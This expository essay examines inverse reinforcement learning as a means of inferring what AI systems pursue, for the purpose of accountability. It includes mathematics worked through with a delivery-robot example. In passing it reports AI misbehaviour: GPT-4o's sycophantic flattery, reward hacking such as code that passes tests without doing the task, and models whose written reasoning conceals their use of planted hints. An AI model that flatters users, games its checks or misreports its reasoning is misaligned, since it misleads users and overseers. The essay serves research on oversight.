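# Inverse reinforcement learning as a means of explaining AI behaviour and holding its makers and operators to account

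## What accountability requires and what an inferred reward function offers

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a set of machine learning methods for inferring an agent's reward function from a record of its behaviour. The agent may be a driver, an animal or a piece of software, and the reward function is a rule for scoring states or actions that the behaviour appears to serve. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) with two uses in mind, teaching machines a skill from an expert's example and finding out what reward a natural system is optimising. Economists have long done similar work under the name dynamic discrete choice, and Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat the two fields as different approaches to the same problem.

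Most IRL research has aimed to teach machines how to behave. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is Google Maps, where researchers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips in order to recommend better routes. More recently, researchers have applied the method to AI systems themselves, including language models, to learn how training has shaped them. This appeals to anyone who has to supervise such systems, because the analyst works from behaviour and does not have to rely on the maker's account. Whether the results can help hold makers and operators to account depends partly on the mathematics and partly on what accountability requires.

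### Accountability as answerability

People often use "accountability" mainly as a term of praise. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), likened the word to "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a narrower meaning, a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Another body can impose these consequences, as when an ombudsman exposes mismanagement and leaves parliament to act on it. But consequences must be possible, or the actor is only volunteering information. Bovens also separates accountability from transparency, since an organisation can publish everything it knows without any particular body scrutinising it.

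A frank explanation can therefore fall short of accountability. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) concerns an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind its chatbot ChatGPT. After the update, the chatbot flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later, then published an account of the training changes, the tests that had looked good, and the expert testers' misgivings that it had set aside. It described the launch as "the wrong call". The post explained a good deal and offered some justification. But the company addressed the public at large and chose what to disclose, and the post gave no forum the means to press it further.

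Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi (2023), in *Accountability in Artificial Intelligence*, apply the same idea to AI and call it answerability. They give it three preconditions: both sides recognise the forum's authority, the forum can interrogate the agent, and its scrutiny limits the agent's power. They then break the relation into seven features, each the answer to a plain question, and apply them to a bank that uses an AI system to decide on a loan.

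| Feature | Question | The loan |
|---|---|---|
| Context | What for? | Granting a loan |
| Range | About what? | The algorithm that evaluates creditworthiness |
| Agent | Who? | The bank |
| Forum | To whom? | The customer |
| Standard | According to what? | Non-discrimination, which the data offend against |
| Process | How? | The customer requests an explanation |
| Implications | What follows? | Possibly a revised decision |

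Novelli and colleagues also distinguish four goals that an accountability regime may pursue. Compliance binds the agent to a standard; for the bank, that might mean testing the algorithm for discrimination before using it. Report means recording conduct so that the bank can explain and justify it to the customer. Oversight means that an auditor or a court gathers evidence and evaluates what the bank did. Enforcement attaches consequences, such as a fine or compensation. An inferred reward function is most useful for report and oversight, which depend on evidence about conduct. It cannot supply the standard or determine the penalty.

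The agent in the table is the bank, not its software. Naming only the bank is still a simplification, because one firm may have collected the data, another trained the model and a third put it to use. Novelli and colleagues link this to the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to an outcome that nobody can determine what each is responsible for.

### States, actions and rewards

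In reinforcement learning, the "agent" is the system that acts, and the firm behind it does not appear in the mathematics. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates the vocabulary with a thermostat that learns to keep a room at 70°F. The state is the current temperature, and the actions are turning the heater on or off. The reward is 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. A policy is the rule, possibly random, by which the thermostat picks an action in each state, such as turning the heater on below 70°F and off otherwise. A trajectory is the ordered record of temperatures and heater actions.

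Add the chances of moving from one state to the next (how fast the room warms and cools) and the result is a Markov decision process, the standard model of sequential choice. Write *r*(*s*, *a*) for the reward from taking action *a* in state *s*. The model assumes that the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

*r*(*s*₀, *a*₀) + *γ* *r*(*s*₁, *a*₁) + *γ*² *r*(*s*₂, *a*₂) + …

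where the discount factor *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the reward and searches for a good policy. The IRL problem runs the other way: given recorded trajectories, find the reward function that best explains them.

IRL methods mostly "ascribe" a Markov decision process to the agent under study, as Arora and Doshi (2021) put it in their survey of the field. The analyst decides what counts as a state, which actions were open, and often which features (measurable properties such as income or the size of the loan) may enter the reward. These choices matter for accountability because, if the analyst of the bank's algorithm leaves postcodes out of the features, no amount of data will produce a reward function that includes them, even if the algorithm has been penalising them.

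### Where a language model's rewards come from

A reward for good answers is harder to write down than a reward for keeping a room warm. Lambert describes how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gets round this problem in three stages. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences between outputs and use them to train a reward model, a separate network that scores outputs in place of human judgement. Finally, they tune the language model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. In the usual set-up, the prompt is the state and the entire reply is a single action, so an episode lasts one step. RLHF is now only one part of what developers do after the initial training on text. They also train models to imitate worked examples and reward them for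 correct answers on tasks where a program can check the result.

A reward model is an imperfect stand-in for what designers want, and a language model can learn to score highly in ways they did not want, which researchers call reward hacking. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) lists some familiar forms: long answers rewarded as if they were factual, agreement rewarded as if it were help, and code that passes the tests without doing the task. OpenAI had a similar problem with flattery in ChatGPT. The company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check.

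OpenAI chose all of those signals and still did not foresee the result. Even afterwards it offered only an "early assessment" that each change "may have played a part". So a firm could give a regulator its full list of training rewards without showing what the trained model had come to pursue. Beigi and colleagues propose to infer this from the model's behaviour, by comparing the replies of a tuned model with those of its baseline (the model before tuning) and asking "what must this agent be optimizing for, given how it behaves?" *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) likewise treats IRL as a way to interpret language models that are otherwise black boxes.

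### What kind of explanation this is

If someone is standing at a stove with a pot of water, most people would say that the person wants to cook some pasta, rather than that the pot and the hob were available. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024) uses this example to introduce teleological explanation, which accounts for behaviour by the goal it serves. IRL yields explanations of this type. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) describes the way people infer each other's mental states in everyday life as a form of IRL.

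A stated end has a practical advantage over a bare list of decisions, which is that one can reason from it to cases that have not come up. Ng and Russell called the reward function the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Rawat and Rust give an example from economics. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, with little variation over the years, so past data could not directly show what a lower tax would do. Economists inferred car buyers' preferences from their choices under the high tax and used these to compute what the same buyers would do under others. A forum often wants just this sort of answer: would the bank's system have refused the loan if the applicant had lived elsewhere? (The answer is only as good as the inferred preferences, of course.)

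Feature attribution, another way to explain a decision, divides the credit for an output among the inputs. It might show that the applicant's postcode lowered the score. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) applies a version of it to an agent's actions, their measurable outcomes, and the agent's predictions of those outcomes. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) describes a method for tracing an AI agent's action to the material in its history that led to it. Both methods suit a customer asking about one decision. An inferred reward suits that customer less well, because the analyst needs many decisions to estimate it and it describes the pattern across them. It would suit an auditor who wants to know what trade-offs the bank's system makes.

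Researchers can also read a network's internal activity. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested how much this helps to answer "what if" questions. They gave an AI agent a transcript of another model's behaviour and asked whether a particular edit to the prompt would change that behaviour. The agent did no better when it could consult any of three tools that read the model's internal activations. The tools usually detected both the feature in question and the behaviour, but hardly ever the connection between them. One tool, which describes activations in ordinary sentences, stated a causal link for only 0.6% of the claims where the edit did matter. All three tools had helped auditors look for deliberately planted quirks in earlier exercises, so this result is not a reason to dismiss them. But it suggests that seeing a network's internal activity is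 not enough to explain why the network behaves as it does. Inferred reward functions should also be tested on whether they help to answer "what if" questions.

The easiest way to get an explanation of a model's behaviour is to ask the model. Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and it reads like the account a forum would want. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collects the evidence against trusting this reasoning. In one set of experiments, researchers slipped an answer into the prompt, and the models usually adopted it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In another case, Claude 3.5 Haiku described adding 36 and 59 digit by digit and carrying, but its internals showed that it had also relied on something like a lookup table.

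Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, and Barez and colleagues cite a warning that hint experiments can overstate the problem. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) also reports findings that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to complete the task. Still, a forum that relies on a system's stated reasons will want something to check them against. A reward function inferred from the system's behaviour could provide that check, since it does not depend on the system's own explanations.

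### An argument in five premises

The case for using IRL in accountability comes down to an argument with five premises:

1. A forum needs to know what the system was working towards.
2. A reward function inferred from the system's record states this.
3. The record fixes the reward closely enough for the question asked.
4. The people who judge can understand and check the result.
5. The finding bears on what some person or firm must answer for.

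If all five hold, a forum can use an inferred reward function as evidence for or against an AI system's makers and operators. None of the five is obviously true in general.

The premise that a forum needs to know the system's aim has some official support. Novelli and colleagues quote a glossary by the European Commission's expert group on AI, under which an accountable person "must be able to explain their aims, motivations, and reasons". But many judgements do not depend on aims. Under strict liability, a firm is responsible for the harm whatever anyone was trying to do, and a forum can apply a rule about unequal refusal rates by looking only at the rates. The premise is most plausible when knowing the aim changes what the forum should expect the system to do next. A regulator who learned that ChatGPT was aiming for users' approval would know to look for problems beyond flattery, for instance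 in answers to medical questions, where the most pleasing answer may not be the most helpful.

An inferred reward may also only describe what a system did in the language of goals, rather than identify what it was working towards. According to *Intention-aware policy graphs*, people attribute intentions to an agent as long as its actions are not entirely random and some purpose can make sense of them. An IRL algorithm is built to account for behaviour with a reward, so it will return one even from the log of a thermostat that merely follows a fixed rule.

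Observed behaviour does not identify a single reward function. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy: a large set of reward functions makes the same behaviour optimal. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) points out that every policy is optimal under a reward of zero everywhere, so this answer always fits but is useless. Behaviour also only partly reveals the agent's model of the world, as *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) explains. A lending system that turns down applicants from one district may put an extreme weight on avoiding defaults, or it may have an ordinary weight and a false estimate of how often people there default. The refusals would look the same in either case, but the remedies would differ. Beigi and colleagues accept that they may not recover the exact reward used in training, and instead seek an objective that faithfully explains how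 tuning changed the model's behaviour, which is enough for some questions. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis on the accountability of autonomous systems, argues that a model of a black-box agent built from its traces must be accurate enough for an accountability process before it is used in one.

A correct result can still be useless to the people who receive it. Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues, in *Is Explanation the Real Key Factor for Innovation?* (2020), imagine a cash machine whose user types "one hundred" instead of "100". The component that reads the amount fails and reports an alphabetical character at index 0. The report is accurate, but it doesn't help the part of the system that has to resolve the problem with the customer. A judge who receives a reward function as a list of four hundred weights is in much the same position. Besides understanding the reward function, a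 forum has to be able to question it, which here means challenging the analyst's choice of features or having someone else repeat the inference.

Lastly, the finding has to be connected to a person or a firm. Williams, Cloete and colleagues (2022) argue in *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems* that demands for transparency or explanation have little effect unless someone is answerable for meeting them. An inferred reward describes software, so to matter in an accounting it must be linked to something people did, such as choosing a training signal or launching despite their own testers' doubts. OpenAI made that link when it wrote that interpreting user feedback correctly was "ultimately our responsibility". A bank that bought its scoring model from a supplier could say, perhaps truthfully, that it did not know what the model was rewarding. The forum would then have to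 decide whether the bank should have found out.

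## How a reward function is inferred from behaviour

A bank that cannot see inside its supplier's scoring model can still learn about the model by studying its decisions, and so can a regulator. As a simpler example, suppose a delivery robot loses 1 point for every minute a trip takes and *c* points whenever it crosses a playground. Local parents want to know *c*, the number of minutes the robot must save before it will drive among their children. The robot's log records two trips. The robot crossed the playground on the first, when that saved 4 minutes, and went round on the second, when crossing would have saved only 1 minute.

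Engineers asked questions like this long before machine learning researchers did. Kalman posed the "inverse optimal control" problem in 1964 and solved it for systems with a single input, according to lecture slides from McGill University (2024). Ng and Russell were the first to state it for Markov decision processes. Later researchers each fixed some weakness in earlier methods, and these fixes matter here because the methods do not all infer the same *c* for the robot.

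### Rewards that make the record optimal

Ng and Russell's starting assumption is that the agent always takes the best available action. If the number of states is finite, the reward function is just a list *R* with one number per state. Write *P*₁ for the table of chances of moving between states under the observed actions, and *P*ₐ for the same table under some other action *a*. The observed policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action *a*,

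(*P*₁ − *P*ₐ)(*I* − *γP*₁)⁻¹*R* ≥ 0

Here *I* is the identity matrix and *γ* the discount factor. The expression (*I* − *γP*₁)⁻¹*R* gives the total discounted reward expected from each state if the agent keeps behaving as observed. Multiplying it by *P*₁ − *P*ₐ compares the expected reward from the states the observed action leads to with that from the states *a* would lead to. The inequality therefore requires that no single departure from the observed behaviour would increase the expected reward.

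Leaving discounting aside, crossing gives the robot 4 − *c* points more than going round when it saves 4 minutes, and 1 − *c* points more when it saves 1 minute. The robot crossed to save 4 minutes, so 4 − *c* ≥ 0. It did not cross to save 1 minute, so 1 − *c* ≤ 0. So *c* is between 1 and 4. Another trip on which crossing saved 2 minutes would narrow the range to between 1 and 2 if the robot crossed, or between 2 and 4 if it went round.

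To choose among the rewards that pass the test, Ng and Russell used two preferences. As The Gradient explains, they preferred rewards that make the observed action clearly better than the next best one, and small rewards, with zeros in most states. Their objective adds up the gap between the best action and the runner-up across all states, then subtracts a penalty proportional to the size of the rewards. The problem is linear, so a computer can solve it quickly.

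In the robot's case the two gaps are 4 − *c* and *c* − 1. They add up to 3 whatever *c* is, so the first preference has no effect and the penalty on size alone determines the result, which is *c* = 1, the lowest value allowed. That figure should not reassure parents, because it comes from a preference for small numbers and not from anything the robot did.

The method can do well on larger problems. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker, 2025) tested it on a grid of 16 by 16 squares with a known reward. Given the best move for every square, the program took 1.65 seconds to return a reward with a cosine similarity of 0.85 to the true one (a random reward would score about 0). The best moves under the two rewards agreed in 94% of the squares. But this test was easier than most real investigations would be, since few investigators will ever have an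 agent's complete and perfect policy.

Real records are rarely so consistent. Suppose the robot goes round one day when crossing would save 3 minutes, and crosses on another day to save 2. The first choice requires *c* to be at least 3 and the second at most 2, so no value fits. Zhu and colleagues note that when an agent switches between conflicting subgoals, the method is likely to return a reward of zero everywhere. To avoid this, they cut the record into stretches, each with its own subgoal, and fit a reward to each.

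Another remedy is to relax the inequalities. The version in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes slack variables, which let the observed actions fall somewhat short of the best. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) lets each demonstrator fall short of the best possible total by a stated amount, and keeps every reward that remains possible. If the robot may fall short by up to 1 point on each trip, *c* can lie anywhere from 0 to 5.

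### Matching the totals

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a machine to perform as well as an expert, and they noticed that it could do so without the correct reward. (IRL papers call the agent under study the "expert", however badly it behaves.) They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, *w* · *φ*(*s*). The value of a policy *π* is then *w* · *μ*(*π*), where

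*μ*(*π*) = E[*φ*(*s*₀) + *γφ*(*s*₁) + *γ*²*φ*(*s*₂) + …]

is the discounted total of each feature that the policy can expect to run up. For the robot, *μ* is a pair of numbers, total minutes and total crossings. If two policies have nearly the same totals, they earn nearly the same reward under any weights of limited size, including the true ones.

The algorithm keeps a collection of policies and repeatedly looks for weights under which the expert beats all of them by the widest margin *t*:

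maximise *t* subject to *w* · *μ*(expert) ≥ *w* · *μ*(*π*ⱼ) + *t* for every policy *π*ⱼ found so far, with ‖*w*‖ ≤ 1

The algorithm then computes the best policy for those weights, adds that policy to the collection and repeats the process until the margin is close to zero.

The algorithm starts with a policy that never crosses the playground. Compared with that policy, the robot's record has 4 fewer minutes and 1 more crossing. The weights that favour the robot's record by the widest margin penalise minutes and reward crossings, with a crossing worth a quarter of a minute. The best policy for those weights crosses on both trips, so the algorithm adds it to the collection. If *c* is the penalty for a crossing, in minutes, the next weights must make the robot's record better than always crossing, which requires *c* > 1, and better than never crossing, which requires *c* < 4. The margin is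 widest at *c* = 2.5, where the two advantages, *c* − 1 and 4 − *c*, are equal. The best policy at 2.5 behaves exactly as the robot did, so the algorithm stops. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, describes most IRL algorithms as a similar loop of two coupled steps.

Abbeel and Ng proved that the loop ends after a limited number of rounds with behaviour about as good as the expert's, judged by the expert's own unknown reward. They also stated that it "does not necessarily recover the underlying reward function correctly". The guarantee is enough for someone teaching a robot to drive, but not for someone trying to establish what a robot was pursuing, because it covers the quality of the behaviour and not the accuracy of the inferred reward.

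Abbeel and Ng's driving experiment shows what inferred weights could add to a bare record of behaviour. One of the researchers drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles. In one style the driver stayed off the road on the right but came back on to hit cars. In another the driver kept to the middle lane and ignored all other traffic. In both styles the car was in collision 6% of the time, so an accident log would show the same collision rate for each. When the driver sought out cars, the algorithm gave collisions a weight of +0.108, the largest of the six weights published for that style. When the driver ignored them, it gave collisions a weight of +0.009, against +0.813 for staying in the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng say only that the weights "generally make intuitive sense", which is fair, because there was no true reward to compare them with.

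### Weighing the candidates by probability

Both methods so far end with a single answer or a range, and neither indicates how sure anyone should be. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), treated each recorded action as evidence that makes some rewards more probable and others less. For that they needed an agent that can make mistakes. They assumed what researchers now call Boltzmann rationality, under which the agent chooses better actions more often:

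P(*a* | *s*) = exp(*βQ*\*(*s*, *a*)) / Σ exp(*βQ*\*(*s*, *b*))

where the sum runs over all the actions *b* open to the agent. *Q*\*(*s*, *a*) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and acts as well as possible afterwards. The coefficient *β* measures how reliably it picks well. At *β* = 0 it chooses at random, and as *β* grows it comes close to always taking the best action.

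Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the probability of each reward function after seeing the record:

P(*R* | record) ∝ P(record | *R*) × P(*R*)

The last term is the prior, the probability the investigator assigned to *R* before observing the agent's behaviour. The method also assumes that the agent's policy stays the same over time, so the investigator can multiply the probabilities of separate actions.

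Suppose that *β* = 1 and that *c* can only be 0, 2 or 5, each equally likely at the start. With two options, the chance of crossing on the 4-minute trip is 1/(1 + *e*^−(4 − *c*)), and the chance of going round on the 1-minute trip is 1/(1 + *e*^(1 − *c*)). For *c* = 2, these are 1/(1 + *e*⁻²) = 0.881 and 1/(1 + *e*⁻¹) = 0.731.

| *c* | Chance of crossing to save 4 minutes | Chance of going round when crossing saves 1 | Product | Posterior |
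|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.982 | 0.269 | 0.264 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.731 | 0.644 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.269 | 0.982 | 0.264 | 0.23 |

The equal priors cancel, so each posterior is its product divided by the sum of the three products, 1.172. (The rounded figures add up to 1.01.) Strict optimality rules out 0 and 5, but under Boltzmann rationality they together keep 45% of the probability, because a robot that places no value on avoiding playgrounds might have gone round by mistake, and one that places a high value on it might have crossed by mistake.

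If the robot made each choice five times instead of once, the probability that *c* = 2 would rise to about 0.98. The posterior also depends heavily on the coefficient *β*. With the original two trips, the probability that *c* = 2 is 0.99 if *β* = 5 but only 0.34 if *β* = 0.1, barely above the prior of one third. An investigator who reports a posterior without the value of *β* therefore leaves out much of the result.

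The prior has the same kind of influence when there is little data. An investigator who began 80% sure that the robot ignores playgrounds, and split the rest equally among the other possibilities, would still be 70% sure after two trips. Ramachandran and Amir treat the prior as a way to include knowledge about the problem, such as the expectation that most states carry little reward. They also proved that Ng and Russell's algorithm, when given the expert's full optimal policy, returns the most probable reward under a prior of that kind. *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2011) extended this result to most of the IRL algorithms that existed by then. The older methods therefore had priors too, but they were less visible. This is an argument for using the Bayesian form in any dispute, since the other side can see the prior and object to it.

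Realistic problems have too many candidate rewards to list in a table. Ramachandran and Amir's program instead samples possible rewards, visiting the more probable ones more often, and averages them. They tested it on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states and two kinds of imperfect agent, one that had not finished learning and one that looked only a limited number of steps ahead. Its estimates were substantially closer to the true rewards than those of Ng and Russell's algorithm. Ramachandran and Amir also proved that acting on the average reward, which is about 2.2 in the robot's case, minimises the expected loss from not knowing the true one.

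### Whole routes instead of single turns

Boltzmann rationality applies to one action at a time, so it can give equally good routes different probabilities. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) illustrates this with three equally good routes between two points, two of which share their first stretch of road. A model that chooses turn by turn gives the separate route a probability of 50% and the other two 25% each.

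Their other complaint concerned Abbeel and Ng's method. Many different mixtures of behaviour produce the same feature totals, and nothing in the method says which mixture to prefer. Ziebart and colleagues chose the one with maximum entropy, meaning the one that matches the recorded totals and is otherwise as noncommittal as possible. It gives a route *ζ* with feature totals *f*(*ζ*) the probability

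P(*ζ* | *θ*) = exp(*θ* · *f*(*ζ*)) / *Z*(*θ*)

where *θ* holds the reward weights and *Z*(*θ*) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Equally good routes are now equally likely, and better ones are exponentially more so. This form is exact when actions have certain outcomes, and an approximation otherwise.

The program fits the weights by adjusting *θ* until the feature totals the model predicts match the recorded ones. The robot crossed once in two trips. At *c* = 2 the model predicts 0.881 + 0.269 = 1.15 crossings, which is too many, so *c* must rise. At *c* = 2.5 it predicts 0.818 + 0.182 = 1, and the fitting stops. Choosing the widest margin also gave *c* = 2.5, partly because the example is so simple.

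When every route is treated as a separate option, the fitted value of *c* can depend on how the map is drawn. Suppose the map shows two equally long routes round the playground, on opposite sides of the same street. The model now has two ways of going round and one way of crossing, so it predicts fewer crossings at any given *c*. The fitted value drops from 2.5 to about 1.8 (2.5 minus the natural logarithm of 2), although the robot's behaviour hasn't changed. A defendant's expert could fairly object to counting the two pavements as separate routes.

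Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using GPS records that covered more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks. The road network had over 300,000 segments, and they described each route with 22 features based on its road types and turns. After fitting the weights to a fifth of the usable trips, they predicted routes for the remaining 7,403 from the start and the destination. The predicted route matched at least 90% of the actual route on 53% of trips, compared with 43% when they assumed that drivers take the fastest route and 50% with the turn-by-turn model. Predicting trips that were not used for fitting is a sensible check on any inferred reward. Here the inferred reward gave modestly better predictions than the fastest-route assumption, but they still missed more than a tenth of the actual route on nearly half the trips.

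Ziebart and colleagues also converted the fitted weights into seconds to show how much extra driving time a left turn or a mile of local road was worth to a driver. Each additional road segment was worth 1.4 seconds. The robot's *c* is the same kind of number, measured in minutes per playground.

### Learning without a map

An analyst can compute the best route through a street network for any set of weights. For a machine with many joints, moving under physics that nobody has written down, that calculation is out of reach, and so is a hand-made list of features. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the calculation with a contest between two learned models. One is a policy that acts in the environment, or in a simulator, and learns to pass for the expert. The other, called the discriminator, examines a move from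 state *s* to state *s*′ by action *a* and estimates the probability that it came from the expert:

*D* = exp(*f*) / (exp(*f*) + *π*(*a* | *s*))

Here *π*(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the learning policy would take that action, and *f* is a function that the discriminator adjusts. The policy receives a reward of log *D* − log(1 − *D*) for each action, so its reward rises as its actions look more like the expert's. Training alternates between the policy and the discriminator until, ideally, the discriminator can tell the policy's actions from the expert's no better than chance.

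At that point *f* describes how good each action is compared with the alternatives in the same state, which is not quite a reward. If the robot's true *c* is 2, *f* would show that going round is 2 points worse than crossing on the 4-minute trip, and that crossing is 1 point worse than going round on the 1-minute trip. Those two facts reproduce the log perfectly but don't help predict what the robot would do on a new trip where crossing would save 3 minutes. Knowing that the penalty for being on a playground is 2 lets us predict that the robot would cross.

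Fu and colleagues therefore split the function into two parts:

*f* = *g*(*s*) + *γh*(*s*′) − *h*(*s*)

The term *h* accounts for how well a state places the agent to earn later reward, leaving *g* as the reward for the state itself. Apart from a constant, *g* provably equals the true reward if the true reward depends only on the state, actions have deterministic outcomes, and the states are suitably connected.

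The researchers then tested whether the inferred rewards still worked when circumstances changed. A simulated four-legged "ant" learned to run from a reward that the researchers hid from the algorithm. After inferring a reward from the ant's movements, they shrank and disabled its two front legs and trained a new policy on the inferred reward. The ant turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, scoring 130 on average. With a policy that only copied the original movements, it scored −59 and did not move forwards. Training on the true reward gave 316, so the inferred reward was good enough to teach the ant to move forwards but much less effective than the true one.

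Restricting *g* to the state lowered the score on a running task with a simulated "half-cheetah" whose body did not change. The restricted version scored 892 and the unrestricted one 1,840. Fu and colleagues had chosen to give up some flexibility in return for a reward that carries over to new conditions. A forum asking what a system would have done in other circumstances would want to make the same choice, provided that the system's reward depends only on states. A penalty for being on a playground meets that condition, but one for braking sharply does not, because braking is an action.

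### What an investigator must supply

In Russell's original statement of the problem, which Ramachandran and Amir quote, the given information is measurements of the agent's behaviour "in a variety of circumstances", measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of the environment, but working methods need rather more than this.

| Input | For the robot | What an outsider usually has |
|---|---|---|
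| Logs of states and actions | Each junction, the routes available and the turn taken | Scattered sightings; the operator holds the full log |
| Features | Minutes and playground crossings | A free choice, but often not the data to compute them |
| Model of the environment | A street map with travel times | A public map, but not the robot's own estimates |
| Assumption about rationality | Boltzmann with *β* = 1 | A free choice, but little means of checking it |
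| Comparison policy (often) | The software before an update, or a plain shortest-route planner | A planner it can write itself, but seldom the earlier software |

The most common obstacle is inadequate logs. Parents with cameras could film every crossing and still learn little about *c*, because they would miss the trips on which the robot went round and would not know how many minutes each choice saved. The method can also require a lot of data. By Abbeel and Ng's formula, with two features scaled between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, about 1,750 recorded trips are enough to guarantee coming within a tenth of the maximum score with 95% confidence. This is a worst-case figure, and they needed only two minutes of driving for each of their own driving styles. Even with enough trips to guarantee good imitation, the inferred weights may be wrong.

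The model of the environment has to describe the world as the system represented it. If the robot's outdated map showed that crossing would save 6 minutes when it really saved 4, the correct upper limit on *c* is 6, and an investigator with an accurate map will set it too low. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that none of the standard methods is robust to errors in the transition probabilities or the discount factor. AIRL needs no written model, but only because its policy can try things out, which an outsider with only a log cannot do. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, point out that in this situation the analyst cannot explore behaviour missing from the data. Language models are easier in this one respect, because each new word is added to the text so far and the next state is always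 known.

An outsider can easily choose an assumption about rationality, but a wrong one can badly distort the inferred reward. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), most algorithms assume optimal, Boltzmann-rational or related maximum-entropy behaviour. The 2022 analysis found that assuming Boltzmann rationality is substantially more robust to misspecification than assuming strict optimality, which tolerates none. Even so, Skalse and Abate (2024) conclude in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that very mild errors in the assumed link between reward and behaviour can produce very large errors in the inferred reward.

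*Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a short-sighted agent that settles for a small reward nearby because it cannot see a larger one further off. An analyst who assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the distant reward was not worth much more. In the paper's experiments, wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality harmed the inference far more than the irrational behaviour itself did. To find out whether the robot plans its whole route or only the next few streets, an investigator would have to set it test journeys, which requires the operator to hand over the robot or a working copy of its software.

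## Why the same behaviour fits many reward functions

The delivery robot's log narrowed the penalty for crossing a playground to between 1 and 4 minutes, and more trips would have narrowed it further. But even a very long record leaves some doubt about a reward function, because different reward functions can produce exactly the same behaviour. How much those functions differ determines whether the record is enough to answer a forum's question.

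### Rewards that no record can separate

A reward function that is zero everywhere fits any record of behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) points out that watching the agent in more environments does not rule this function out, since an indifferent agent may happen to behave just like one with a goal. The analyst therefore has to assume that the system has a goal. For the robot, the assumed goal is to save time.

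Multiplying every reward by the same positive number also changes nothing, because the best plan stays the best. A robot that loses 1 point a minute and 2 points a crossing behaves like one that loses 10 points a minute and 20 a crossing. Amin and Singh compare this to counting in dollars or cents. Expressing the crossing penalty in minutes removes the problem, since a crossing is as bad as 2 minutes of travel for both robots. Under Boltzmann rationality the scale does affect behaviour, but only through its product with the coefficient *β*. Doubling the rewards and halving *β* leaves every probability unchanged, so an analyst who guesses *β* is also guessing the scale of the rewards.

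Potential shaping, which Ng and colleagues described in 1999, can do more damage. Take any function Φ that gives each state a number, and add to the reward for every move from *s* to *s*′ the amount

*γ*Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

Over a whole trajectory the additions come to

[*γ*Φ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + *γ*[*γ*Φ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + *γ*²[*γ*Φ(*s*₃) − Φ(*s*₂)] + … = −Φ(*s*₀)

because each *γ*Φ(*s*₁), *γ*²Φ(*s*₂) and so on appears once with a plus and once with a minus. What is left depends only on the starting state, which the agent cannot change. Every plan from that state gains or loses the same amount, and the best plan is still the best.

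Suppose the robot loses 2 points when it enters a playground and nothing when it leaves. If Φ is 10 on playgrounds and 0 elsewhere, and there is no discounting, the shaped reward gives the robot 8 points for entering and takes away 10 for leaving. A crossing still loses the robot 2 points in total, so it drives exactly as before, as long as no trip ends on a playground. But a parent who saw "+8 for entering a playground" in an expert's report would be badly misled, because single inferred rewards mean little until someone adds them up over a whole course of action.

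Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how much freedom remains. They studied an agent whose choices are random but favour better actions, much as under Boltzmann rationality. Choose any function *v* that assigns a value to each state. There is then exactly one reward function that produces both the observed policy *π* and those values:

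*f*(*s*, *a*) = *λ* log *π*(*a* | *s*) + *v*(*s*) − *γ* Σ *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *v*(*s*′)

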